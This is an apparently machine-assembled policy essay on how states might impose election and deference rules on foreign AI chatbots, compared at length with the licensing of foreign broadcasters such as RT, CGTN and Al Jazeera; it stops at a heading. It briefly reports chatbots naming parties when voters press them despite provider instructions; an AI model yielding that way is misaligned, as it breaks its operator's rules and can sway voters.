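# Imposing local behavioural requirements on AI models built and controlled abroad

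## What is required of a foreign model, and who controls its behaviour

A behavioural requirement is a legal rule about what an AI model may, must or must not say or do. It governs the model's answers, unlike rules on data protection, security or paperwork, which govern how a company handles information. States have long set comparable rules for broadcasters and election campaigns. The difficulty with AI is that the model usually comes from another country. OpenAI wrote in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that only a few countries can develop the most capable models, and the rest must adapt someone else's. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has an interest in that view, but the description is fair.

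*Boca de IA* (2026), a study by the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), tested how seven chatbots respond when asked whom to vote for in that year's Brazilian presidential election. Foreign companies run all seven, six of them American and one, DeepSeek, Chinese.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that millions of Americans were also turning to AI for election information and that chatbots were recommending candidates. The advice can be lopsided. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established online voting tools. Its *AP warns* (2025) reported that one of the same two parties came out on top in over 56% of cases, and for one chatbot in over 80%. Some other parties barely appeared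 even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025).

A larger German test gives a more mixed picture. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 voters on taxes, immigration and climate, and had it name a party for each voter. Their benchmark scores each party as −Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − zᵢ|, where x is the voter's position on an issue, z the party's position and w the importance of the issue to the voter. Gemini agreed with the benchmark in just under 70% of cases. For a slim majority of voters, it chose a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for, so a ban on such advice would have a downside. But it suggested the AfD about 1.5 times as often as the benchmark did, and hardly ever suggested Die Linke or the BSW. Three issues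 cover only a small part of a voter's views, and differing from one benchmark does not establish harm. A regulator would also struggle to assess these differences because nobody can fully explain why Gemini departed from the formula, even though the formula itself is open to inspection.

### From the question to the answer

The voter's message passes through several companies' hands on its way to the model, and they hold very different powers over what comes back.

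Voters also have some control, because a chatbot that declines to choose a party may name one if they insist or reword the question. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, but Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually named a party when pressed.

If the voter uses a phone app, it will in practice have come from Apple's or Google's app store. The store can withdraw the app from a country but cannot edit the model's replies. Encryption normally hides the text of messages from the network operator that carries them, so the operator can block the whole service but cannot remove a single sentence about a candidate.

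The message then reaches the provider's servers, where the difference between a model and a service begins to matter. The model is the trained network that produces text, and the service is the product around it, including its interface, search function, instructions and filters. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), the compliance plan it filed with Brazil's electoral court, relies on this distinction. It accounts for ChatGPT as a working service and discusses the underlying models only where they help explain the service's safeguards.

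Inside the service, the provider places a system prompt before the voter's question. This is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language, which could tell the model not to favour any candidate in a Brazilian election. The model processes the instructions and the question together. The provider may also run an output filter, separate software that checks requests or draft answers and blocks or replaces some of them. Neither tool changes the model itself, and a provider can in principle switch them on for one country only.

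Changing the model means changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Training adjusts these numbers until the model captures patterns in huge quantities of text and other material. Engineers do not enter a view of each candidate, so any lean the model has comes from this material and from later rounds of correction. Fine-tuning is one such round, in which the developer trains the finished model further on chosen examples, such as several thousand election questions with a polite refusal as the right answer. A developer can add or remove a system prompt within minutes, whereas fine-tuning produces a different set of weights, which the developer must then test and maintain.

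The finished answer passes back through the filter to the voter's screen. The provider often rents data centres from another company, the cloud host. The host can shut down the service by cutting off its computing power, but it does not usually write the prompts or the filters.

Two common arrangements alter this picture. In the first, instead of visiting ChatGPT, the voter uses a newspaper's assistant or a bank's help desk that runs on OpenAI's model. The newspaper or bank is then the deployer, which writes its own system prompt and can add filters. OpenAI left such products outside the main scope of its Brazilian plan because, it said, it does not control what other companies add or change, and it assigned the legal duties to those companies. This argument has some merit, though OpenAI still trains the model they all rely on. In the second arrangement, the developer publishes the weights.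 Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and whoever runs a copy controls the service, because the developer's prompts and filters do not bind them.

The company that builds a model also decides which instructions prevail when they conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers (outside businesses that build on the model) can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the ranking as a chain of command that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Objectivity is a default that an explicit instruction can override, although OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise it in ChatGPT. A foreign government has no rank of its own in this chain, so its rule affects the answer only if one of those parties includes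 it in their instructions, or if the service enforces it outside the model.

An episode in Brazil suggests how much a developer's decisions can affect a chatbot's behaviour. In tests for ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026), Meta AI ranked candidates in none of its answers to election questions in March 2026, but in all of them in May. Between the two tests, Meta had replaced its Llama models with a new line called Muse, and the study's second round names that update as a possible cause. The test was small, with about a dozen questions to each chatbot. Meta AI had also been blocking election questions in March, so the company may have removed a filter when it replaced the model, and outsiders cannot tell which change was responsible.

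### Three kinds of local norm

The norms that governments want to apply fall roughly into three groups, and they make unequal demands on the technology.

Some requirements concern harmful content. Brazil's electoral rules, for example, bar AI providers from creating or altering audiovisual material to put candidates into nude or sexual scenes, as described in Tech Policy Press' *Brazil is preparing for its first real AI election*. Many developers already forbid such images everywhere for their own reasons, so a local rule like this often requires little change.

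Election norms, such as Brazil's 2026 ban on chatbots recommending candidates, protect the vote. Complying with such a rule requires local knowledge, because the service has to recognise which election a question is about, who is standing and when the rule applies.

Deference norms are local rules or customs of respect towards rulers, religion, national symbols, elders or rank. The Decoder article *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* relays a report by the news site Semafor that OpenAI was working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates, using fine-tuning rather than full retraining to save money. One anonymous source told Semafor that the UAE wanted the chatbot to project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The claim rests on that single source and describes a customer's wish in a commercial deal rather than a law,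 but it shows what a deference norm can involve. A filter can catch a sexual image or a candidate's name, but respect for a ruling family is harder to enforce this way because it depends on emphasis, tone and omission across thousands of topics, few of which mention the family.

Deference can affect a model's tone, as when it addresses an older user with the proper honorific, or the facts it presents, as when it leaves out a ruler's failures. OpenAI makes roughly this distinction for ChatGPT. Localisation, meaning the adaptation of a model to one country's language, law or norms, may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. Where the law compels an omission, the company undertakes to tell the user what kind of material is missing and why.

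### Rules about results and rules about process

A legislature can write any of these norms as a rule about results or a rule about process. A rule about results limits what the answer may contain, for example by banning recommendations of a candidate. Under a rule about process, the company must take certain steps, such as testing the model for recommendations at set intervals and reporting the findings. Brazil's electoral court uses both, since it bans recommendations and also requires companies to describe how often they stress-test their safeguards.

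The main advantage of a results rule is that outsiders can check compliance without anyone's permission. ITS Rio's researchers needed only a new free account on each service and a list of questions. But they had to interpret the Brazilian text, which forbids providers to "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" candidates. With no settled case law on those verbs, they chose to count any ranking as a breach, whatever its basis. On that reading, a chatbot that refuses to name the best candidate but lists the contenders in the order of the latest poll still breaks the rule. A court might well read the rule more narrowly.

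The other complication is that models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. OpenAI told the Brazilian court this, and added that its safeguards do not remove every risk. The company benefits from saying so, but the point is technically sound. A model left to answer freely will break an absolute ban at some rate, and someone has to decide what rate the law will tolerate. A provider can get much closer to full compliance by blocking the whole subject, as Meta AI did in March, but this also denies an answer to voters who only want to know who is standing.

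Process rules, by contrast, suit norms that are hard to word exactly, and they do not require perfection from a system that works by probabilities. But a company can carry out every required test while its chatbot still recommends candidates. Checking compliance also requires records that only the company holds. Many passages are blacked out in the public version of OpenAI's plan, and only the court receives the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. A process rule is therefore worth very little against a provider that does not respond to the authorities. A results rule at least lets the authorities establish a breach without the provider's help, though they still have to act on it.

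### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law treats making a rule and enforcing it as separate powers. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (2024), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, explains that sovereignty includes both, but they do not extend equally far. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* distinguishes jurisdiction to prescribe, which is the authority to make law for persons or conduct, from jurisdiction to enforce, which is the authority to compel compliance. Jurisdiction to adjudicate lies between them, and courts exercise it when they apply the law to a case.

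Countries have broad power to make laws that apply to conduct abroad. A country needs a "genuine connection" with what it regulates, and a substantial effect inside its territory is one accepted connection. Competition authorities have long used this basis against foreign cartels that raise prices at home. The same reasoning readily covers a company in California whose chatbot advises Brazilians, in Portuguese, on a Brazilian election. Other countries, including the one where the company is headquartered, may also have a genuine connection, and customary international law has no rule for deciding whose claim comes first. A provider can therefore face two valid laws that conflict.

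A state may not enforce its requirements on another state's territory unless some rule permits it, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927. So Brazilian officials cannot enter a data centre in the United States to edit a system prompt. A Brazilian court can fine the company that runs the model, but it can collect the money only if the company has assets within its reach or a foreign court helps.

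Being based abroad does not always protect a provider from local law. In the early 2000s the American company Yahoo! had to stop advertising Nazi memorabilia for sale in France, and its executives faced criminal charges there, as Internet Society's *The Internet and extra-territorial application of laws* (2018) recounts. Yahoo! had a French subsidiary, whereas the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot told the Italian data protection authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority rejected that answer and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, according to its notice of 30 January 2025, Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The dispute concerned data, not behaviour, but a company could give the same reply to a rule about elections or religion. Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over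 Data Concerns* noted that the app was no longer available in the stores run by Apple and Google, which also control users' access to it.

The legal scholar Uta Kohl argues in *Internet Jurisdiction & Public International Law* that states increasingly rely on a small group of global actors to preserve the space in which local law applies. That works best where a relationship already exists. Courthouse News reported ahead of the 2026 election that Brazil had had memorandums of understanding with social media companies since 2018, but had none with OpenAI. OpenAI nevertheless filed a long plan with the electoral court, while DeepSeek told the Italians that their law did not apply. Both companies develop their models far from the regulator, so distance alone cannot explain the difference. A country's hold on a provider whose staff, servers and weights are elsewhere might be a subsidiary, a bank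 account, paying customers, or a permission to operate that the company does not want to lose.

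## How states set licence conditions for foreign broadcasters

Television regulators had to work out how to apply local rules to foreign channels decades before chatbots. A channel made in Moscow, Beijing or Doha reaches viewers abroad through a local cable network, satellite platform or broadcast frequency, and the state can require a licence to use any of these. A licence condition is an obligation attached to the licence, and a holder who breaks it can lose the licence. The regulator needs no power over the studio abroad, because it can order local companies to stop carrying the channel.

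Countries place the duty to comply on different parties. In Britain, a company holds a licence for the channel itself. Canada regulates the cable and satellite companies that carry foreign channels rather than licensing the channels. India requires a locally registered company to apply for permission, while China limits the places that may receive a foreign channel. Whoever holds the permission usually bears the cost of compliance, and a cable company with hundreds of channels may decide that one of them is not worth the effort.

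### Britain's ladder of sanctions

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, requires news on the channels it licenses to show "due impartiality", meaning impartiality appropriate to the subject and the type of programme. The requirement is stricter for major political controversies, where a channel must include a suitably wide range of significant views and give them due weight, in the same programme or a clearly linked one. Foreign state broadcasters may present their government's view but must also include other views.

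Ofcom handles complaints and monitors channels itself. A minor breach may lead only to a published decision. *Sanction (117)19 Autonomous Non-Profit Organisation (ANO) TV Novosti*, Ofcom's 2019 ruling on the Russian channel RT, describes the statutory sanctions it can impose for serious, deliberate, repeated or reckless breaches. The mildest is an order to broadcast a correction or a summary of the findings, or not to repeat the programme. The next is a fine for each contravention of up to £250,000 or 5% of the channel's qualifying revenue, whichever is greater, and the most severe is revocation of the licence.

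Over ten years, Ofcom used all of these against RT, a news channel funded by the Russian state. Ofcom's *Notice of a Decision under Section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990*, the 2022 document that ended RT's licences, lists 15 breaches recorded between 2012 and 2017. Eight concerned accuracy or impartiality. In another, RT ran an item about the success of the UK Independence Party just after voting began in the 2014 European elections, although British channels must stop discussing election issues when the polls open. Ofcom's senior staff met RT's several times to explain the impartiality rules, and after one serious breach RT had to broadcast a summary of Ofcom's findings.

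In the spring of 2018, RT broke the impartiality rules seven times in six weeks. Most of the programmes were about the war in Syria or the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. Ofcom fined the channel £200,000 and ordered it to broadcast a summary of the findings three times. RT, which averaged 2,300 British viewers at any given moment, had argued that it was too small to harm democratic debate. Ofcom answered that an exemption for small broadcasters would make the rules easy to circumvent.

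RT then went almost four years without another recorded breach. It had appointed a senior employee to handle compliance and placed an editor with experience outside Russian media in each news team. A British-based adviser trained its staff every year in Moscow, Washington and London. This is the best evidence from the British cases that licence conditions can change what a foreign state channel broadcasts, but it is not conclusive. The annual training began in 2017, before the seven breaches, so training alone did not prevent them. Ofcom noted that it had found no reason to investigate RT during those years, which is weaker evidence than a systematic check of RT's output. The fine may have mattered less than the threat of a harsher penalty, since TVBEurope's *Ofcom has fined broadcaster RT £200,000* reported that the sanctions would not take effect while RT's court challenge was under way.

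The Chinese state channel CGTN responded in much the same way when Ofcom examined its reporting of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Ofcom's *Sanction 138 (20) CGTN* concerned five news programmes broadcast between August and November 2019. No viewer had complained about their impartiality. Ofcom found four through routine monitoring and the fifth while handling a complaint about a different item in the same programme.

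CGTN argued in its defence that the protesters would not talk to it. One of its correspondents estimated that she had approached more than 50 protesters and supporters, and the channel described them as hostile to reporters from mainland China. Ofcom rejected this defence because a presenter can summarise an absent party's view or put it to the other guests as a question. Britain's requirement therefore applied to the finished programme, and a sincere but unsuccessful effort to interview the other side did not satisfy it.

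CGTN hired Nick Pollard, a former head of Sky News, to train staff in Beijing and London. It also wrote new editorial guidelines, sent two experienced correspondents from North America to Hong Kong and added a producer to supervise the coverage. Ofcom knew of no further impartiality breaches after that, but it was not convinced that these steps would have been enough to prevent more. CGTN still maintained that all five programmes had complied, and Ofcom had already found it in breach of the same rules over its coverage of Hong Kong protests in 2014. In both cases the broadcaster paid for the extra staff and training. The British audience was small, but a licence from a respected regulator was valuable enough for a state broadcaster to spend money on keeping it.

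### When the licence holder does not run the channel

British law requires the licence holder to have "general control" over what the channel shows, because a fine or an order achieves little if it goes to a company that cannot alter the programmes. Woods (2021) explains in *Ofcom Revocation of Star China Media Limited Broadcasting Licence* that a holder cannot sub-let its licence or act as another body's puppet.

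Press TV, Iran's English-language state channel, lost its UK licence under this rule. In 2011 Ofcom fined the licence holder, a London company called Press TV Limited, £100,000 for an interview with the journalist Maziar Bahari, which the channel had obtained under duress while he was in an Iranian prison. During the hearing, the company suggested that its parent company in Tehran had editorial control, according to *Ofcom revokes Iranian state broadcaster's UK licence*. Ofcom gave the channel 35 days to change its structure, *Ofcom fines Iranian broadcaster £100,000 over interview* reported.

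The fine alone failed, as Press TV neither paid it nor changed its structure. Ofcom described the channel as "unwilling and unable" to pay, New Statesman (2012) reported. On 20 January 2012 Ofcom revoked the licence, and Press TV came off the Sky satellite platform. Digital TV Europe's *Press TV loses UK licence* (2012) quotes the formal ground, which was that the London company had not shown that it had general control of the programmes and so had ceased to provide the service. Press TV called the licensing point a "pretext". BBC News' *Iran's Press TV loses UK licence* reported that the channel also described the revocation as "a clear example of censorship". Ofcom maintained that the licensing point had nothing to do with the Bahari interview, though the problem had come to light at the hearing about that interview.

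Nine years later, Ofcom applied the same rule to CGTN. Ofcom (2021) found that the licence holder, Star China Media Limited, distributed the channel in Britain but did not choose its programmes, and that none of the people who ran the channel appeared to work for Star China. CGTN accepted this, and in September 2020 it had applied to transfer the licence to China Global Television Network Corporation, which did have editorial control.

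That company faced a different prohibition, because British law bars political bodies, and any company they control, from holding a broadcasting licence. State funding alone does not disqualify an applicant, but the Chinese Communist Party controlled this one through China Central Television, the state broadcaster. CGTN had promised to restructure and separate itself from China Central Television, but it never did, and its application lacked crucial information. Ofcom revoked the licence on 4 February 2021, after spending most of a year trying to resolve the matter.

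Star China could not keep the licence because it did not control the channel, and the company that did control it was too close to a political party to take over the licence. Together, the two rules effectively banned any channel controlled by a ruling party, however balanced its news. CGTN's training courses and new guidelines made no difference because the revocation did not depend on the content of its programmes. The control rule is still important for AI regulators, because a country that only asks a foreign provider to register a local subsidiary may end up with a sales office that has no power over the system prompt.

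Ofcom fined Star China £225,000 in March 2021, after revoking its licence, The Courier reported. Of this, £125,000 was for the Hong Kong coverage and £100,000 was for the case of Peter Humphrey, a British investigator whose apparent confession the channel had broadcast. Ofcom's *Decisions* records another £100,000 fine for the unfair treatment of a Mr Gui. Star China appealed against the impartiality fine, arguing that a channel already off the air needed less deterrence. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the fine also had to deter other broadcasters. According to Press Gazette, the judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, could see why Ofcom would not want broadcasters to think they could reduce a penalty by giving up their licence.

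The removal of CGTN also hurt Britain, because China banned BBC World News after threatening to retaliate. CGTN regained access to some British viewers through another country's licence.

Ofcom revoked all three of RT's British licences on 18 March 2022, after deciding that RT's owner was no longer "fit and proper" to hold a licence. This test is separate from the sanctions for individual breaches. Ofcom had opened 29 investigations into RT's coverage within about two weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February. In early March, Russia introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading what it considered false information about its armed forces, and the authorities reportedly regarded the word "war" as false. Ofcom concluded that under such a law it "appears impossible" for RT to obey the British code when covering the invasion.

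Ofcom gave RT two days to respond, then extended the deadline by five days, and reached its decision before completing any of the 29 investigations. RT objected that it could not prepare a proper answer in the time or find lawyers in Britain. There was little practical urgency, because European Union sanctions had already driven the channel off British screens on 2 March, although Ofcom pointed out that RT could have found another carrier while it still held a licence. Ofcom's prediction about RT's coverage held up, as it later found breaches of the impartiality rules in all 29 cases.

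RT's earlier history suggests that a state broadcaster can adapt to foreign rules when its own government tolerates the result. Once Russian law made it dangerous for RT's journalists to adapt, the British conditions no longer influenced the channel's content, and Ofcom could only decide whether to keep the channel.

### Canada's conditions for Al Jazeera

The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) keeps a list of foreign channels that Canadian cable and satellite companies may carry. In 2003, a cable company and the industry's trade association asked the CRTC to add Al Jazeera's Arabic news channel, which is based in Qatar. About 1,200 submissions supported the request. More than 500 opposed it, many of them citing violently antisemitic remarks made by guests or contained in viewers' emails that a presenter had read out.

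The CRTC (2004) did not think the remarks justified keeping Al Jazeera out. It had seen only a small number of translated extracts, with little context, from a channel that had broadcast around the clock since 1996. Many came from a single talk show, and most were well over two years old. But the CRTC thought the risk of further abuse was real enough to need a safeguard. The trade association argued that Al Jazeera should answer for its own programmes. The CRTC called this "simply not viable" because it had no jurisdiction over the channel and was linked to it only through the licensed distributors.

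The CRTC, Canada's broadcasting regulator, imposed its conditions for Al Jazeera on the distributors that wanted to carry it. They had to keep a recording of every programme for four weeks, or for eight if someone complained. They also could not distribute comment likely to expose people to hatred or contempt on grounds such as race, religion or sex. Canadian rules normally forbid distributors to cut or alter programmes, but the CRTC allowed them to do so solely to remove such comment.

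The CRTC expected distributors to be able to bear the burden because most large ones already kept recordings of their own programmes, and each company could decide how closely to watch the channel. It also regarded the restriction as mild, since viewers would still receive Al Jazeera. It had rejected removal from the list as its main tool, as "too blunt an instrument" for what might be a small portion of the programming.

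The industry disagreed about the cost from the start. Distributors would have to monitor a live Arabic channel 24 hours a day and answer for anything they missed. Michael Hennessey, president of the cable association, said the conditions "guarantee al-Jazeera would lose money in Canada", according to *Yes Means No for al-Jazeera in Canada*.

No distributor seems to have accepted the conditions for carrying Al Jazeera's Arabic channel. When the CRTC (2009) considered the network's English channel, the dissenting commissioner Marc Patrone wrote that distributors had "to this day" declined to carry the Arabic one. Al Jazeera told the CRTC (2015) that none had ever agreed, and called the conditions an "effective denial" of the original request. Al Jazeera had an interest in saying so, but Patrone gave the same account even though he wanted stricter treatment of the network. The conditions therefore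 worked as a ban, which the CRTC had expressly tried to avoid.

The conditions did not change any of Al Jazeera's programmes. Some Canadians already watched the channel through unauthorised satellite dishes in 2004, and by the time of the later application its website was receiving close to five million views a month from Canada. Those viewers saw whatever the network chose to show them, with no Canadian company recording or cutting it.

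In November 2009 the CRTC approved Al Jazeera English without conditions, much more readily than it had approved the Arabic channel. Under a policy adopted in 2008, it admitted foreign news channels unless there was clear evidence that they would break Canadian rules, and opponents of Al Jazeera English produced no recordings or transcripts of abusive comment. Al Jazeera had offered to consult Jewish organisations at least twice in the first year, and B'nai Brith Canada, which had opposed the Arabic channel, did not oppose this one. The CRTC took the offer as a sign of commitment to balanced coverage but did not make it binding, so nobody had to show that the meetings affected any programme.

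In 2015 the CRTC changed the terms for the Arabic channel as well. It moved the duties from the distributors to Al Jazeera, which now had to keep the recordings, supply an English or French transcript after a complaint, and avoid broadcasting abusive comment. If Al Jazeera failed, the CRTC could remove it from the list. In 2004 the CRTC had said that it could not regulate the channel directly and had considered removal too blunt a power, but it now relied on both the channel and the power to remove it. It could do so because a place on the list is a kind of permission, and Al Jazeera had spent more than a year asking for better terms. Distributors no longer faced the cost that had kept them from carrying the channel.

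The CRTC also reminded Al Jazeera that the feed shown in Canada must be the original, not a version modified for the country. Al Jazeera could therefore comply only by controlling what it broadcast everywhere. An AI provider has more flexibility because it can give its service different instructions in each country. But the 2004 case points to a risk for any government that wants to make deployers responsible for a model's behaviour. A bank that had to answer for every sentence an American model produced might well decide not to use it.

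### China, India and Singapore

China kept foreign channels away from most of its population. Under its broadcasting administration's 2004 measures on overseas satellite channels, an approved channel could be shown only in hotels of three stars or more that served foreigners, in apartment buildings reserved for foreigners, and in a few other designated places. The broadcaster had to renew this permission, known in China as "landing rights", every year and deliver its signal through a state-appointed agent.

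Because the signal was delivered centrally, the Chinese authorities could black out a single report during a broadcast, which Ofcom and the CRTC could not do. Hotel guests in Beijing became used to BBC and CNN screens going dark when the subject was Tibet or Tiananmen. The state did the censoring itself, so the broadcaster had little expense and did not have to change the programme it sent to the rest of the world. For ordinary Chinese households, these landing rights amounted to a ban. Beijing could still withdraw the annual permission, as it did from BBC World News in 2021, but the BBC lost only a small audience of hotel guests and foreign residents. China's rules for AI services cover the general public and regulate what a model may say in much more detail.

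India allows foreign channels into ordinary homes only if someone in the country is responsible for them. The downlinking guidelines of 2005, which the government replaced in 2011 and again in 2022, required the applicant to be a company registered in India. The company could be entirely foreign-owned, but it had to own the channel or hold exclusive rights to distribute it in India. It also had to keep recordings for 90 days and follow the programme code in the country's cable television rules. Cable operators could carry only registered channels, which gave the government a second means of control.

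Several deference norms in India's programme code forbid attacks on religions, criticism of friendly countries, and aspersions on the integrity of the president and the judiciary. This wording leaves officials so much discretion that a foreign newsroom cannot easily predict how they will apply it.

Under India's guidelines, the government could suspend a channel for up to 30 days for a first violation and up to 90 for a second, with revocation for a third. In April 2015 the government took Al Jazeera English off the air for five days because it had shown maps of Kashmir that did not match India's official borders. A suspended channel loses some of its audience but can return, so the broadcaster still has a reason to correct the fault. An inaccurate map is also easy for a broadcaster to correct and for an official to check, while violations of the prohibition on criticising friendly countries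 are hard to correct and check.

The closest parallel to an election rule is Singapore's Broadcasting Act, which allows a minister to declare that a foreign broadcaster is engaging in the country's domestic politics. Local companies then need the minister's approval to carry the broadcaster's channel, and the approval can limit how many people receive the channel or require a deposit. The law can therefore reduce the channel's audience, but it leaves the channel to decide whether to change its coverage.

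In 2001 Singapore's Parliament added a power to limit the audience of a foreign broadcaster that the minister declares to be engaging in domestic politics. It modelled this on a power the government had already used against the foreign press. In 1987 the government cut the permitted circulation of the *Asian Wall Street Journal* from about 5,000 copies to 400 after the newspaper refused to print an official's letter. No foreign television channel appears to have received a declaration, which could mean that the threat has been enough or that broadcasters had little interest in Singapore's elections. Limiting a channel's audience is less drastic than removing the channel, and no one has to monitor its broadcasts and cut sentences from them. But the broadcaster has no clear rule to follow, because the minister decides what counts as engaging in domestic politics.

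## Broadcasters licensed in another country

Ofcom and the CRTC could impose conditions on foreign channels because those channels needed a licence or a local company to reach viewers. Direct broadcasting satellites removed that need by transmitting foreign channels to a small dish on the viewer's roof, so the viewer's government had no cable company to give orders to.

Before direct-broadcast satellites went into commercial use, the Soviet Union and many developing countries wanted a rule of prior consent, under which nobody could aim a television service at a country without its government's agreement. The United States and its allies replied that this would give every government a veto over what its citizens watched. The majority favoured consent and got most of what it wanted in the UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982). A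 state that plans or authorises a satellite television service must promptly notify the countries meant to receive it and consult any that ask. The service may begin only after those steps, and on the basis of agreements or arrangements. Only the International Telecommunication Union's technical rules apply to signals that unavoidably spill over a border.

The UN General Assembly adopted the principles by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. *Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen* (1984) records that Western states voted against them. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. The countries best able to launch the satellites had refused the prior consent rule, and it never became a working system of permissions.

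### The country-of-origin rule

Western European governments took the opposite approach. In 1989 the European Community adopted a country-of-origin rule for television, under which a service that is lawful where it is established may be received elsewhere without a second licence. The rule survives in the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive. Kokoly (2020) explains in *Exceptions to the Principle of Free Transmission and Retransmission of Audiovisual Media* that the home state makes sure its broadcasters obey its own law and a set of minimum standards common to all members, including a ban on incitement to hatred. In return, the other states let the channels in. Each broadcaster therefore has exactly one regulator.

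The Council of Europe, which has more member states than the EU, wrote a similar rule into its European Convention on Transfrontier Television, also in 1989. Britain is still a party after leaving the EU, and some EU members, including Sweden, never ratified it.

Both texts let a receiving state act in serious cases. Under the convention, it must first complain to the home state. It may then provisionally suspend the channel if a manifest, serious and grave breach of certain rules, such as the ban on inciting racial hatred, continues for two weeks. For lesser breaches it must wait eight months. It may never suspend a channel for unfair news coverage, even though the convention requires broadcasters to present news fairly.

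The EU directive originally allowed an exception only for programmes that gravely harmed minors or incited hatred. The broadcaster had to have offended at least twice in the previous 12 months, and the receiving state had to consult the home state and submit its measure to the European Commission. A 2018 revision added public health and public security as grounds, with a faster procedure for urgent security cases. Even with the Commission's approval, the receiving state acts against the companies that distribute the channel on its territory rather than fining the foreign broadcaster.

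Lithuania used this procedure three times and Latvia once before the revision took effect. All four cases concerned incitement to hatred on television channels aimed at Russian-speaking minorities, and the Commission approved every one. A small state can therefore use the exception successfully when it has evidence of grave and repeated breaches.

Sweden restricted alcohol advertising on television, but two broadcasters based in Britain showed it to Swedish viewers. Their programmes were in Swedish or had Swedish subtitles, they sold advertising for the Swedish market and held licences for Sweden's terrestrial network, and nobody could watch them in Britain by cable or satellite. Sweden invoked a clause in the EU's broadcasting directive against broadcasters that settle abroad to avoid stricter rules. In January 2018 the European Commission rejected the request because Sweden had not proved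 that the companies had moved for that purpose. One had set up in Britain in 1986, before the directive existed and years before Sweden joined the EU, so it could hardly have moved to exploit the directive. A channel could therefore broadcast entirely for one country and still be regulated by another.

### What Germany and Lithuania were allowed to do

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show how much room a receiving state has when it does not use the exceptions. Roj TV was a Kurdish-language satellite channel with a Danish licence. Turkey complained to the Danish authorities, but the Danish broadcasting board found no incitement in the channel's programmes (CEJE, 2011). In 2008 Germany prohibited Roj TV and its parent company from operating in Germany, arguing that the channel called for violence between Kurds and Turks and supported recruitment for the PKK, a Kurdish armed group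 that the EU lists as a terrorist organisation.

The judges agreed that conduct of the kind Germany described would count as incitement to hatred. But that finding meant that only Denmark could decide whether the programmes in fact contained incitement. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Germany cannot prevent the retransmission on its territory of programmes in Kurdish* (2011), Germany could not stop Roj TV from reaching German homes. It could still treat the channel as a banned association, which allowed it to forbid the channel to make programmes in Germany and to outlaw events supporting it and screenings in public places such as stadiums. Matzneller (2011), in *Judgment in RojTV/FRG Preliminary Ruling Procedure*, notes that the order did not affect private viewing.

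Denmark, the home state, held the decisive power over Roj TV and eventually took it off the air. A Copenhagen court fined the channel in 2012 for promoting the PKK, and an appeal court took away its right to broadcast the following year. Germany had spent about four years restricting the channel's peripheral activities.

In April 2016 NTV Mir Lithuania, a mainly Russian-language channel run by the British company Baltic Media Alliance, showed a programme about Lithuanian and Latvian collaboration in the Holocaust and supposed neo-Nazi policies in the Baltic states. The Lithuanian regulator found that the programme contained false information and incited hatred. A month later the regulator ordered distributors to offer the channel only in pay-television packages for 12 months.

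*Pay-to-view restriction on foreign TV channel now permissible* (Ó Fathaigh, 2019) points out that the regulator had not used the directive's exception procedure, so the order was lawful only if it did not count as a restriction on retransmission. The judges held that it did not. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A Member State may, for reasons of public policy such as combating* (2019), Lithuania had a public policy aim and had regulated how distributors sold the channel, but anyone who subscribed could still watch it. The judges did not see this as adding a second control of the programmes to Britain's.

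That last step is hard to accept as stated. The regulator had watched a programme, judged its content and imposed a burden because of it, which looks very much like a second control. The ruling protects the ability to watch but lets a state make watching less convenient. Lithuania could reduce the casual audience without proving repeated offences to Brussels, but its order did not change the programmes.

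### CGTN's return through France

The country-of-origin rule can also undo a regulator's decision. After Ofcom revoked CGTN's licence in February 2021, the channel also disappeared from Vodafone's German cable network, because German distributors had relied on the British licence.

CGTN did not need a licence from another regulator. Under the directive, a broadcaster without a European base falls under the jurisdiction of the country from which its signal is sent up to the satellite or, failing that, the country whose satellite capacity it uses. CGTN used a satellite of the French operator Eutelsat, and in March 2021 the French regulator, then called the CSA, confirmed that the channel came under French jurisdiction. French law required no prior licence for such a channel. Vodafone put CGTN back on air in Germany. Because Britain and France are both parties to the Council of Europe's convention,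 CGTN could also reach British viewers again without a licence from Ofcom.

Neither of Ofcom's main objections applied after the move. France did not apply Britain's bar on channels controlled by a political party, and the convention does not allow a receiving state to suspend a channel over unfair news. The French regulator, the CSA, could act against incitement to hatred through the satellite company, as it had done with Al-Aqsa TV, a Palestinian channel that had repeatedly broadcast such material since 2006. The European Commission (2010) closed a legal case against France after the CSA took those measures. The Chinese channel's choice of satellite had thus determined which country's standards applied to it in Britain.

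### The European Union's ban on RT and Sputnik

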